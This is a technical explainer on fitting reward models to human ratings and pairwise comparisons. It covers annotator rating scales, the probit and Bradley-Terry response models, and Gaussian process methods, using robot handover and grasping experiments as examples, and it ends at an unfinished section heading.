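# Learning reward models from relative preference feedback with unknown rating scales

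## Rewards, returns, ratings and comparisons

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers from human judgements how good a piece of behaviour is. Engineers can then train a robot or a language model to behave in ways that people would judge better. They use reward learning when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. The two main kinds of judgement are ratings, where a person gives one piece of behaviour a number, and comparisons, where a person says which of two pieces is better. Ratings are hard to interpret, even though they seem more informative than comparisons, because the computer doesn't know each person's scale. A 7 from a generous judge may indicate worse behaviour than a 5 from a severe one.

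### Handing over a bottle

The running example is a robot that hands someone a bottle of water. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, built one from a seven-jointed arm and a three-fingered hand. Seven numbers control how it hands over the bottle. They set how stiffly the arm follows its planned path, how easily the fingers open once the person pulls, and how near the person's hand must be for the camera tracking to start and to stop.

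A *policy* is the rule that picks the robot's actions from its situation. In this robot the policy looks at the speed of the approaching hand and draws settings for the seven numbers. One recorded run, from the approach to the release, is a *trajectory*: a sequence of states and actions. (For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt with its response.) *Reward* scores a single step. A reward for this robot might subtract a little for every hundredth of a second in which the bottle jerks, and add something at the moment the person has hold of it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, often with later steps counting for less:

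$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Nobody had such a formula for a pleasant handover, so Kupcsik and colleagues learned a *reward model*, a function fitted to human judgements that predicts reward or return for behaviour nobody has judged. This reduced the number of times the robot had to hand a bottle to a person. It made 40 real handovers before the first change of policy and 10 more before each later one. In between, the reward model scored simulated draws of the settings, with no person involved.

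After each handover, the person either gave a *rating* from 1 to 10 or made a *comparison*, saying whether this handover was better than another but not by how much. Both judgements concern the whole run, so what Kupcsik and colleagues call a reward is, strictly, a return. The unobserved value behind a person's ratings and choices is usually called the *latent reward*. We write it as $r$ from here on, even when it applies to a whole trajectory.

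Kupcsik and colleagues noticed that people used ratings mostly for very good or very bad handovers, where they felt sure of themselves. This fits the psychological findings that *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) collects in favour of comparisons. People find relative judgements easier and make them with less variance, partly because rating requires them to remember an absolute scale, which drifts.

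### Rating scales as functions

Write $s$ for the number that annotator $j$ reports for a handover with latent reward $r$. Then

$$s = g_j(r) + \text{noise},$$

where $g_j$ is an increasing function, the annotator's *rating scale*. In the simplest case it is a straight line, $s = a_j r + b_j$ plus noise. The slope $a_j > 0$ says how widely the annotator spreads the numbers, and the offset $b_j$ how leniently the annotator starts.

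Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assume only that each rater's function is strictly increasing. They describe two reviewers of conference papers, one who always scores between 0.6 and 1 and one who always scores between 0 and 0.4. An offset would correct that difference. It would not correct their second example, in which one reviewer's 0.2 is equivalent to the other's 0.1, but the first reviewer's 0.3 is equivalent to the other's 0.9. Much work on peer review still uses a linear function, including *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) and the central results of Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*. Tan and colleagues put the noise inside the function, $s = g_j(r + \text{noise})$, so the reviewer misperceives the paper and then accurately reports that perception. A steep slope magnifies noise inside the function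 but not noise added to its output.

Three invented annotators watch the same five handovers, with the noise left out:

| Handover | Latent reward $r$ | Ana, $7r + 2$ | Ben, $15r + 60$ | Cara, $15r^2 + 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 63 | 60.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 69 | 65.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 72 | 69.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 75 | 75 |

Ana and Ben agree about the handovers and rank them identically, but Ben's lowest raw rating is 51 points above Ana's highest. If Ana had watched the robot on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, a model fitted to their pooled ratings would mostly have learned to tell the two days apart.

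Real people differ in this way. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) used calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, so that differences in the replies would come from how people use the scale. Among about 3,350 online respondents, they found substantial differences that correlated with demographic traits. Their method assumes that one person's scale is a *positive affine transformation* of another's, which means multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant. Kaiser (2026), commenting on the paper, lists this first among its four assumptions. It holds between Ana and Ben, but not between Cara and either of them.

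### Order, gaps, and a fixed zero

Cara ranks the handovers in the same order as Ana and Ben and shares Ben's end points, but her scale does not preserve the relative sizes of the gaps. The gap between handovers 2 and 3 is twice the gap between handovers 1 and 2, and this ratio holds in both Ana's ratings (2.8 against 1.4) and Ben's (6 against 3). In Cara's ratings, the ratio is eight.

*Ordinal* information is order alone, and any increasing function preserves it. *Interval* information also includes the ratios of differences, and in general only positive affine transformations preserve it. Tan and colleagues use this standard, counting recovered qualities as perfect if they equal the true ones up to a positive slope and an offset, because the gaps are then in proportion. A scale with a fixed zero and a fixed unit, such as length in metres, also lets us say that a handover is worth three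 units, or twice as much as another. Ana's and Ben's ratings don't support such claims, since Ana's highest rating is four and a half times her lowest, while Ben's is one and a quarter times his.

Knowing the order of five recorded handovers is enough to pick the best one. Choosing between policies takes more, because a policy's results vary from run to run and the usual aim is the highest *expected* return. Suppose one policy delivers handover 3 every time, while another delivers handover 1 or handover 5 with equal chances. The first policy is better by latent reward, 0.6 to 0.5. It is also better by Ana's numbers (6.2 to 5.5) and Ben's (69 to 67.5). By Cara's numbers, the second policy is better, 67.5 to 65.4, even though she ranked every handover correctly.

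The best evidence on how much a nonlinear rating scale matters in practice comes from surveys of life satisfaction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) replicates more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers and allows the response scale to be mildly nonlinear, about as much as people's scales are in experiments. The signs of the effects hardly change, but their relative sizes become unreliable. Although surveys differ from handovers, the same arithmetic applies, and trading speed against smoothness in a handover depends on relative sizes.

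### From noisy values to choices

Comparisons contain no numbers, so modeling them requires a *response model*, which gives an assumed probability of each answer given the latent rewards. The two main response models both assume that a person's impression of the same option varies randomly.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, observed that the same person comparing the same two handwriting samples does not always choose the same one. He concluded that a sample produces a slightly different impression each time. Let handovers A and B have latent rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, and let the impressions be $r_A + \epsilon_A$ and $r_B + \epsilon_B$, where the two errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The person chooses A when A's impression is the higher, that is, when $\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A < r_A - r_B$. The difference of two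 such errors is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Hence

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the *probit* model. Thurstone used it the other way round, to get from the observed share of choices to the distance between two samples. If 76% of choices favour A, the distance is almost exactly one $\sigma$. He took the wobble itself as the unit and called the origin arbitrary. He was also frank that his psychological scale was "at best an artificial construct", spaced so as to make the impressions come out normal.

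Bradley and Terry published the other model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess in the 1920s. It gives every item a positive worth $w$ and sets

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}.$$

The same story of noisy impressions leads here if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. With spread $\beta$, the probability that A's impression stays below $x$ is $\exp(-w_A e^{-x/\beta})$, where $w_A = e^{r_A/\beta}$. Multiplying B's probability of staying below $x$ by the density of A's impression at $x$, and integrating over all $x$, leaves exactly the fraction above. In terms of latent rewards it reads

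$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)/\beta}}.$$

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, relay a 1967 argument for using the Gumbel distribution. If an impression is the strongest of many small stimuli, its distribution often tends to a Gumbel, which leads to the Bradley-Terry model. If it is the average of those stimuli, its distribution is roughly normal, which leads to the probit model. Hardly anyone chooses between the models for this reason. The fitted results are usually very similar, and the logistic formula is easier to handle.

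*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) applies the model to a taste test in which tasters compared four versions of a food product in pairs. The fitted worths were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. The model gives the second version a probability of $0.52/(0.52 + 0.11)$, about 83%, of being chosen over the first; tasters chose it in 112 of 140 trials, or 80%. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but the model can still estimate the third's chance of being chosen, about 62%, because both were compared with the other two. Multiplying all four worths by ten would not change the model's percentages, so Bradley scales the worths to add up to 1 by convention.

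In both formulas the *noise scale*, $\sigma$ or $\beta$, determines how large a difference in latent reward must be before choices become reliable. A person picks the better handover three times in four when the gap is $0.95\,\sigma$ under probit, or $1.10\,\beta$ under Bradley-Terry. The person's error rate approaches zero as the noise scale shrinks towards zero, and approaches one half as it grows. Many papers use the inverse of the noise scale, called the precision or inverse temperature. For reward learning, Bewley and colleagues replace $r_A$ and $r_B$ with returns and call $\beta$ the temperature.

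### Gaussian processes

A response model links latent rewards to answers, but predicting the rewards of unseen runs from people's judgements also requires a link between the latent rewards of different handovers. A *Gaussian process* provides this link through a probability distribution over whole functions, in which a function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Kupcsik and colleagues placed one over the reward function of the bottle robot, whose inputs are the seven settings and the speed of the hand. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) uses one for robot rewards learned from comparisons alone. *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a newer handover robot, using the same probit formula to tune stiffness, damping, look-ahead time and the force that releases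 the object.

Two functions specify the process. The *mean* gives the expected reward at each input before any data; many users set it to zero. The *kernel* $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the rewards at two inputs. Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, takes as a typical choice the squared-exponential kernel, which for a single input is

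$$k(x, x') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The *length scale* $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation between rewards falls as their inputs move apart. If $\ell$ is 100 newtons per metre of arm stiffness, the rewards of handovers at 275 and 375 have a correlation of 0.61. At 275 and 575 the correlation is about 0.01, so a judgement on one handover gives almost no information about the other. The *amplitude* $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the reward around its mean, in the reward's own units. A rating scale can therefore enter the prior through the mean and the amplitude. For example, a prior with a mean of zero and an amplitude of one is a very poor fit for someone who rates between 60 and 75.

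Updating this prior on people's judgements gives a posterior, which has an expected reward and an uncertainty at every input. The uncertainty is small near handovers that people have judged and rises towards the prior's level further away. Benavoli's example is a woman who compares room temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees. After 19 comparisons, none of which involved 18 degrees, the posterior is still uncertain about whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40, the posterior probability that she does is close to 1, although she has still never compared those two temperatures. Her choices are free of error, so they show only the order of her preferences, and any increasing transformation of her utility (the economist's word for latent reward) would explain them equally well. Benavoli therefore sets the amplitude to 1 instead of estimating it.

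### Inherit, cancel or confuse

It is tempting to ask simply whether a reward model absorbs the annotator's scale. That runs together three things that can happen to it.

The model may *inherit* the annotator's scale, so that its predictions are in the same units as the ratings. The ratings part of the bottle robot's model does this by treating a rating as the latent reward plus normal noise, with no slope or offset for the person. Kupcsik and colleagues report that learning raised the expected reward from 6.8 to around 8, measured on a person's 1-to-10 scale.

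The scale may *cancel*. Subtracting one of Ben's noiseless ratings from another removes his offset of 60, since $(a r_A + b) - (a r_B + b) = a(r_A - r_B)$. If he only says which handover was better, and judges by his impressions without first assigning numbers, his answer doesn't depend on $g_j$.

Or the model may *confuse* the scale with noise. Suppose an annotator does pass through numbers, with slope $a$ and normal noise of standard deviation $\tau$ on each reported number, and names the handover with the higher one. The probability of choosing A is then

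$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\,(r_A - r_B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right),$$

and only the ratio $a/\tau$ appears in it. Someone who spreads the numbers twice as widely with twice the noise makes exactly the same choices, so no quantity of comparisons can separate a wide scale from a steady hand.

One model can do more than one of these at once. In the bottle robot's model, the ratings and the comparisons share a single latent reward. The ratings set the unit of that reward, so the noise scale for the comparisons is also in rating points. A person who rates everything between 6 and 8 will therefore seem to need only a very small difference in reward to choose reliably.

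## Fitting a Gaussian process to one expert's numerical ratings

When one person gives all the judgements as numbers, fitting a Gaussian process to them is ordinary regression. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) uses this method to teach a robot hand to grasp a box. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) changes how the robot chooses which attempts to ask the expert about. In both versions, the robot learns its policy and reward model together, and the expert rates only a small share of the attempts.

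### From a grasp to a rating and back

The policy draws settings for the hand's 15 joints. Carrying out the grasp produces a trajectory, which a fixed function reduces to a few numbers, the *outcome features*. For the hand, these were the forces at the fingertips, since the robot had no camera. If the expert rates the grasp, the features and the rating form one data point for the Gaussian process.

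The features reduce the number of inputs to the regression. In a simulated task, the policy had 100 settings to learn, but the reward model had only five inputs. When Daniel and colleagues predicted reward directly from the settings instead, 50 ratings were not enough to reach a good solution. However, two grasps with the same fingertip forces get the same predicted reward, so if the expert rates them differently, the model can only treat the difference as noise.

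Write $x$ for the features of a grasp and $s_i$ for the $i$-th rating. As in the bottle robot's model, a rating is the latent reward plus normal noise, here with variance $\tau^2$. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior for an unrated grasp is normal, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{s}, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

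Here $\mathbf{s}$ lists the ratings, $K$ holds the kernel values between each pair of rated grasps, $\mathbf{k}$ holds those between $x$ and each rated grasp, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the ratings. The variance depends on which grasps the expert has rated. The ratings affect it only through the amplitude, the length scale and $\tau$, which Daniel and colleagues set to maximize the probability of the observed ratings.

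Suppose the expert has rated a single grasp, at 800 on a scale from −1000 to 1000, and that the amplitude is 500 and $\tau$ is 100 (invented numbers):

| Distance from the rated grasp, in length scales | Predicted rating $\mu$ | Uncertainty $\sqrt{v}$ | $\sqrt{v}/\tau$ | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 769 | 98 | 1.0 | no |
| 0.5 | 679 | 251 | 2.5 | no |
| 1 | 467 | 402 | 4.0 | yes |
| 3 | 9 | 500 | 5.0 | yes |

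The last column applies the query rule, which is to ask for a rating only if $\sqrt{v(x)}/\tau > \lambda$. Here $\lambda = 3$, the value Daniel and colleagues used for real grasps. One more rating won't reduce the uncertainty about a grasp much if that uncertainty is no larger than the noise in a rating. The 2015 version adds $\tau^2$ to the variance, which doesn't change the four answers here.

The robot can't produce a chosen set of fingertip forces, so it can only ask about grasps it has already made. An *acquisition function* ranks these grasps. One such function is the probability of improvement, the posterior probability that a grasp beats the best rated one by some margin $\xi$. If the top-ranked grasp already has a rating, the robot asks no more questions until the next round. If it is unrated and passes the threshold, the robot repeats it for the expert to rate, and the computer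 refits the model and ranks the grasps again.

The policy update uses the predicted mean for every grasp, rated or not. Each grasp gets a weight

$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\mu(x_i) - V}{\eta}\right),$$

where $V$ is a baseline, and the computer refits the policy to the weighted grasps. It sets $\eta$ so that the new policy stays within a fixed statistical distance of the old one. Big jumps would take the robot to grasps unlike any the expert has rated, where the predictions are worthless.

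The 2015 version also offers another way to rank candidates, *expected policy divergence*. For each candidate, the computer adds a plausible rating to the data, updates the policy, and measures how far the updated policy is from the one it would have reached without that rating. A rating that would improve the reward model but not change the policy gets a score of zero. On a simulated reaching arm, this method performed as well as probability of improvement while using fewer ratings, and it stopped requesting ratings once the policy had settled, after about 400 attempts. A real robot swinging up a pendulum needed about eight ratings on average over three trials.

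### The arm, the box and the pestle

The simulated arm has five links and must bring its tip to a target. The true reward is 1000 minus 100 times the remaining distance, but the reward model's only input was the joint configuration, so it also had to learn the arm's geometry. A program simulated the expert by returning the true reward plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 20. Performance remained steady up to $\lambda = 1.3$. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 halved the number of ratings but moderately reduced performance, and at $\lambda = 2$ learning began to degrade.

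A programmed expert like this is ideal for the model because its noise is normal and equally large everywhere, and its rating scale has slope one and offset zero. Daniel and colleagues therefore repeated the task with a person who gave ratings on a vertical bar on a screen, and the learning curves were similar. This is only partly reassuring because, according to the 2015 version, the human experts here and in all the robot experiments were the paper's own authors, who knew what the model assumed about their ratings. Daniel and colleagues leave non-expert users to future work.

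In the real task, the hand had to pick up a small cardboard box holding 350 grams of metal. Each of three trials had ten rounds of 15 grasps, which the expert could rate anywhere from -1000 to 1000. The robot learned a good grasp in all three. It asked for 6 ratings in the first trial and 12 in the second. In the third, a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps, and the grasp the robot had learned stopped working. The search moved to grasps unlike any rated before, which raised the uncertainty, so the robot asked for more ratings, 27 in that trial.

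Daniel and colleagues had no correct reward function to compare the results with. They could not use the learned reward either, because the policy had trained on it and errors in the reward would have counted as successes. Instead, they labelled the grasps after the experiments. A grasp scored −1 if the box stayed down or slipped when disturbed, 0 if the hold was stable but the box had turned, and 1 if the hold was stable and the box had kept its orientation. Neither the policy nor the reward model used these labels. An onlooker can check these outcomes, so the labels depend less on a rater's personal scale than a rating of 640 does, but averaging them still treats the step from −1 to 0 as equal to the step from 0 to 1.

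Judged by these labels, the learned reward beat a hand-coded one based on a target for the total force over all the fingers. With the hand-coded reward, the robot picked up the box reliably by the end of two trials and in 10 of the last 15 grasps of the third, but it did not keep the box's orientation. Daniel and colleagues fairly call this reward naive, since it ignored orientation. A better formula may exist, but someone would have to work out which fingertip forces indicate that the box has not turned, while the expert could see whether it had.

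In the last experiment, a single trial, the robot learned to grasp a wooden pestle using only the six ratings from the first box trial. Those ratings were enough for an object of similar dimensions but different shape because the reward model takes only forces as input.

### Why one expert's scale does no harm

The fitted reward is in the expert's unit, so a prediction of 467 means 467 points on that person's scale. If the same expert had rated from −10 to 10, every rating would be a hundred times smaller, and so would the fitted amplitude, $\tau$, the predictions and $\eta$. The ratio $\sqrt{v}/\tau$ and the weights $w_i$ would not change, so the robot would ask the same questions and learn the same policy. The pseudocode in both versions divides by $\tau^2$ instead of $\tau$, which looks like a slip, since the number of questions would then depend on the unit. Only the margin $\xi$ is left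 in rating points. A commonly suggested value, 0.01, is negligible on a scale of thousands but perhaps not on a scale from 0 to 1.

The rating scale's zero point needs more care. Adding a constant to every rating raises the predictions by about that constant near the rated grasps, but hardly at all far from them, where the prediction falls back to the prior mean of zero. Zero is the middle of a scale from −1000 to 1000, but it is the worst possible rating on a scale from 0 to 2000, so the model would rate every unfamiliar grasp as terrible. Subtracting the average rating before fitting largely solves this. The constant then drops out of the policy update, because the weights are only relative.

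So the expert's choice of zero and unit does no harm, as long as they use the same scale throughout. If that scale is fixed but curved, like Cara's, the learned reward has the same curve and the same distorted gaps.

### A second expert

Now suppose two experts rate every grasp. They agree completely about the grasps, but one rates out of 10 and the other out of 100, so a grasp that gets 7 from the first gets 70 from the second. The regression has no input for who gave the rating, so with enough ratings it predicts a value near the average, 38.5, which matches neither expert's rating. Each rating differs from the average by 31.5, and the model can only treat that difference as noise, so the estimate of $\tau$ grows even though both experts are perfectly consistent.

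This also breaks the query rule. If the second expert's number is always ten times the first's, a grasp that the first rates $s$ has an average rating of $5.5s$, and each expert's rating is $4.5s$ away from it. Over many grasps, the ratio of the amplitude to $\tau$ settles near $5.5/4.5$, or 1.22. The uncertainty can't exceed the amplitude, so $\sqrt{v}/\tau$ never gets above about 1.22 (1.58 with the 2015 variance), even for a grasp unlike any already rated, and at $\lambda = 3$ the robot never asks for another rating.

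The pooled model still ranks the grasps correctly as long as both experts rate all of them. If some ratings are missing, it can get the ranking badly wrong. Suppose only the first expert rates one grasp, giving it a 9, while both experts think another grasp is poor and rate it 2 and 20. The model ranks the poor grasp higher because its ratings average 11. If the two experts see entirely different kinds of grasp, the problem is the same as with Ana on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, and the noise estimate doesn't even rise.

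Converting both scales to run from 0 to 1 would fix this invented case, but real raters differ even on a shared form. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyses human reviewers' scores for recordings of an AI agent in use. Differences between fortnightly batches, which include everything that changed in the agent, explained 1.4% of the variance. Adding the identity of the reviewer raised this to 16.2%. One reviewer could also be stricter than another on graded items and more lenient on the deal-breaker flag, so a single correction per person may not be enough. (Estimating each person's scale is the subject of a later section.)

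### One expert whose scale drifts

An expert's rating scale can change during a session. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog by rating each step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the last episode, every dog took the same first step, on a safe but roundabout route. The step's average rating was 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly until then, −18.3 if it had always taken that route, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best one. The experiment shows that earlier behaviour can change the sign of a rating, but it doesn't track changes in any one person's scale, because each participant saw only one of these histories.

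Much smaller shifts happen from one item to the next. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they gave lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. In an experiment from *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, 35 people rated the ellipticity of the same images twice. The difference between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 0.92 when the images came in the same order and 1.03 when the order changed. Changing the order therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variance in that difference, and the rest occurs even when the order stays the same.

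Psychologists dispute the cause. Stewart, Brown and Chater propose in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* that people have no lasting absolute scale and judge each stimulus by its difference from the previous one. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports experimental evidence against that account.

Drift in an expert's standards is hard to detect in active reward learning because the robot improves during the session, so any rise in the standards coincides with the improvement. If the grasps improve by 300 points while the expert's standard rises by 200, the ratings go up by only 100. The most direct check would be a second rating of the same run, but the query rule never selects a run twice. Adding raters helps only if they drift differently. *Reliability of AI Agents* has to assume that its reviewers' standards did not shift together, because a shared shift would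 look exactly like a change in the agent. Psychometricians have models for a moving scale. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) proposes one in which a rater's ability to tell items apart can change smoothly over the sequence, and each score can depend on the item before it.

### How much information a rating contains

Daniel and colleagues chose ratings over comparisons because a comparison carries at most one bit, though they knew that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute ones. In the psychological experiments they cite, people transmitted between 1.6 and 3.9 bits per judgement, enough to distinguish 3 to 15 levels of a stimulus. At that rate, the six ratings in the first grasping trial carried between 10 and 23 bits, while six comparisons would have carried at most 6. Unlike a comparison, a rating can also express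 a strong preference.

The bit counts come from simple stimuli with known right answers, such as tones, lines and pointer positions. They also imply that most of the 2001 whole numbers from −1000 to 1000 are wasted. Noise is a more serious objection. Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by seeing which is higher, so ratings might seem at least as informative as comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven experiments, each with 100 online workers who either gave numbers or compared pairs.

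In all seven tasks, people's direct comparisons had lower error than the comparisons Shah and colleagues derived from numerical answers. For distances between American cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of the derived ones. For counting spelling mistakes, the gap was small, 40% against 46%. Comparing was also faster in every task. Differences between people's private scales can't explain the gap in error, because each derived comparison used two answers from the same person. People evidently don't compare two items by assigning each a number and checking which is larger.

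Comparisons can have lower error per judgement and still be the worse choice, because each one gives less information than a rating. Shah and colleagues show that under normally distributed noise, the best achievable error depends in the same way on the number of items and judgements for both methods, so the better choice depends on how noisy each is. When they estimated the quantities from five workers at a time, comparisons had a clearly lower squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330), and the two methods did equally well for spelling. However, they first had to rescale every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, which assumes the true range is known. They advise measuring both kinds of noise on a small sample before choosing. Daniel and colleagues did not try comparisons on their robot, so it is unclear which method would have worked better. Ratings were at least a reasonable choice,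 given one practised rater and a robot that had to repeat every grasp the expert was asked to rate.

More recently, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by comparing them and by rating them from 1 to 5. Agreement between the experts was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. The advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. But the comparisons gave only a ranking in arbitrary units, so the researchers fixed the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Without those anchors, the average gap between the scores from two fitting methods grew from 0.157 to 0.282 points.

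## Fitting a Gaussian process to pairwise comparisons

Gaussian process regression treats a rating as a noisy measurement of the latent reward at one input. A comparison involves two inputs and doesn't measure the reward at either, so the regression formulas for ratings don't apply. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) keep the same kind of prior and replace the rating noise with the probit response model. Many later methods build on theirs.

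### Finding the most probable rewards

Suppose a person has made $m$ comparisons among $n$ different handovers with latent rewards $\mathbf{r}$. The prior for $\mathbf{r}$ is normal, with mean zero and a covariance matrix $K$ of kernel values. For comparison $k$, let

$$z_k = \frac{r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma},$$

so that the model gives the observed answer a probability of $\Phi(z_k)$. Chu and Ghahramani treat the answers as independent once the rewards are fixed, and therefore multiply these probabilities together. Multiplying by the prior as well gives the posterior, up to a constant. The most probable rewards are those that minimize its negative logarithm,

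$$S(\mathbf{r}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ln \Phi(z_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{r}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{r}.$$

The first term falls as winners move above losers. The second term keeps the rewards near zero and gives similar handovers similar rewards. Without it, a set of error-free answers would push the rewards apart without limit. Both terms are convex, so $S$ has a single lowest point, which Newton's method can find from any sensible starting point.

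At that point $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = K\boldsymbol{\beta}$, where $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ has one entry per handover. Each comparison adds

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\,\frac{\phi(z_k)}{\Phi(z_k)}$$

to the winner's entry and subtracts the same amount from the loser's, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. This amount is large if the result was an upset and nearly zero if the winner was already far ahead. The predicted reward of a handover nobody has judged is

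$$\mu(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i)\,\beta_i.$$

The learned reward is therefore a sum of bumps, pointing up at handovers whose wins outweigh their losses and down at the others.

### One comparison, worked through

Suppose two handovers, A and B, have settings so different that their latent rewards are independent under the prior. Each reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noise scale is 1, and the person prefers A once.

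By symmetry $\hat r_B = -\hat r_A$, so $z = \sqrt{2}\,\hat r_A$. Since $K$ is the identity matrix here, $\hat r_A$ equals its own entry of $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, and the condition for the minimum is

$$z = \frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}.$$

The solution is $z \approx 0.506$, so the most probable rewards are about $+0.36$ for A and $-0.36$ for B.

Predicting the next answer also requires an estimate of how uncertain these rewards are. Chu and Ghahramani use the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature there. Its covariance is $(K^{-1} + \Lambda)^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the first term of $S$. In the example, the variance of $r_A - r_B$ falls from 2 to 1.32. The variance of $r_A + r_B$ stays at 2, because preferring A to B is no evidence about whether both handovers were good or both were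 bad.

Writing $v$ for the variance of the difference, the predicted chance that A wins again is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + v}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.716}{\sqrt{3.32}}\right) = \Phi(0.39) \approx 0.65.$$

Before the comparison, $(r_A - r_B)/\sqrt{2}$ has a standard normal distribution, so A's chance of winning, $p = \Phi((r_A - r_B)/\sqrt{2})$, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average of $p$ is therefore 1/2, and the average of $p^2$ is 1/3. The exact chance that A wins again, having won once, is the second average divided by the first, which is 2/3.

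The kernel extends this result to other handovers. Suppose handover C is one length scale from A and far from B. Nobody has judged C, but its exact chance of beating B rises from 50% to 63%, only because it resembles A, the winner.

### How good is the Laplace approximation?

An error of about 0.01 would hardly matter. But the example is a gentle one, because the noise is as large as the spread of the rewards. If the same person judges far more reliably, with a noise scale of 0.1, the Laplace approximation is much worse:

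| Noise scale | Laplace | Expectation propagation | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The posterior is skewed, which makes the Laplace approximation inaccurate. If the judge is nearly error-free, a win for A rules out almost every negative value of $r_A - r_B$ and leaves the positive half of the prior's bell curve. This half peaks near zero, but its mean is much larger. The Laplace approximation is centred on the peak, so it greatly underestimates A's lead.

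*Expectation propagation* also produces a normal distribution, but it processes the answers one at a time. It replaces the probit factor for one answer with a normal factor chosen to give the right mean and variance, then moves to the next answer, and repeats the cycle until the factors stop changing. With only one comparison, it recovers the exact mean and variance, so the remaining error in the table comes from ignoring the skew. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) describes expectation propagation as more accurate but slower, and uses Laplace for speed.

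The normal approximation can also be avoided. A tutorial by Benavoli and Dario Azzimonti (2026) gives the exact posterior under the probit model, which is a *skew Gaussian process*. Each answer means that a reward difference plus normal noise was positive, so the posterior comes from conditioning a joint normal distribution on all $m$ noisy differences being positive.

No simple formula gives the averages of such a distribution, but a computer can sample from it. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a method that starts from a point satisfying all the conditions and draws a second point from the unrestricted normal distribution. It then traces an ellipse through the two points, finds the arcs that satisfy the conditions, and picks a random point on them. Every point picked this way is a valid sample, so the computer discards none. The drawback is that the restricted distribution has one dimension per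 comparison, whereas the Laplace calculation has one per handover.

Another error affects all three methods. Chu and Ghahramani derive the probit formula by adding noise to each item's reward, and multiplying the answers' probabilities assumes that this noise is independent in every comparison. But if a person watches a handover once and misjudges it, the same mistake affects every comparison they make with it. For three equally good handovers, the chance that A beats both B and C is 1/4 if the noise is independent in each comparison and 1/3 if the person forms a single impression of each handover.

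Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons of room temperatures, with one fixed error per temperature. The usual probit model fitted the errors as if they were real preferences, and its uncertainty was much too small. They instead give each item its own unknown noise value and infer these values along with the rewards. Anyone collecting comparisons of recorded behaviour therefore needs to know whether people watch each recording again or judge from memory.

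### Setting the noise scale and length scale

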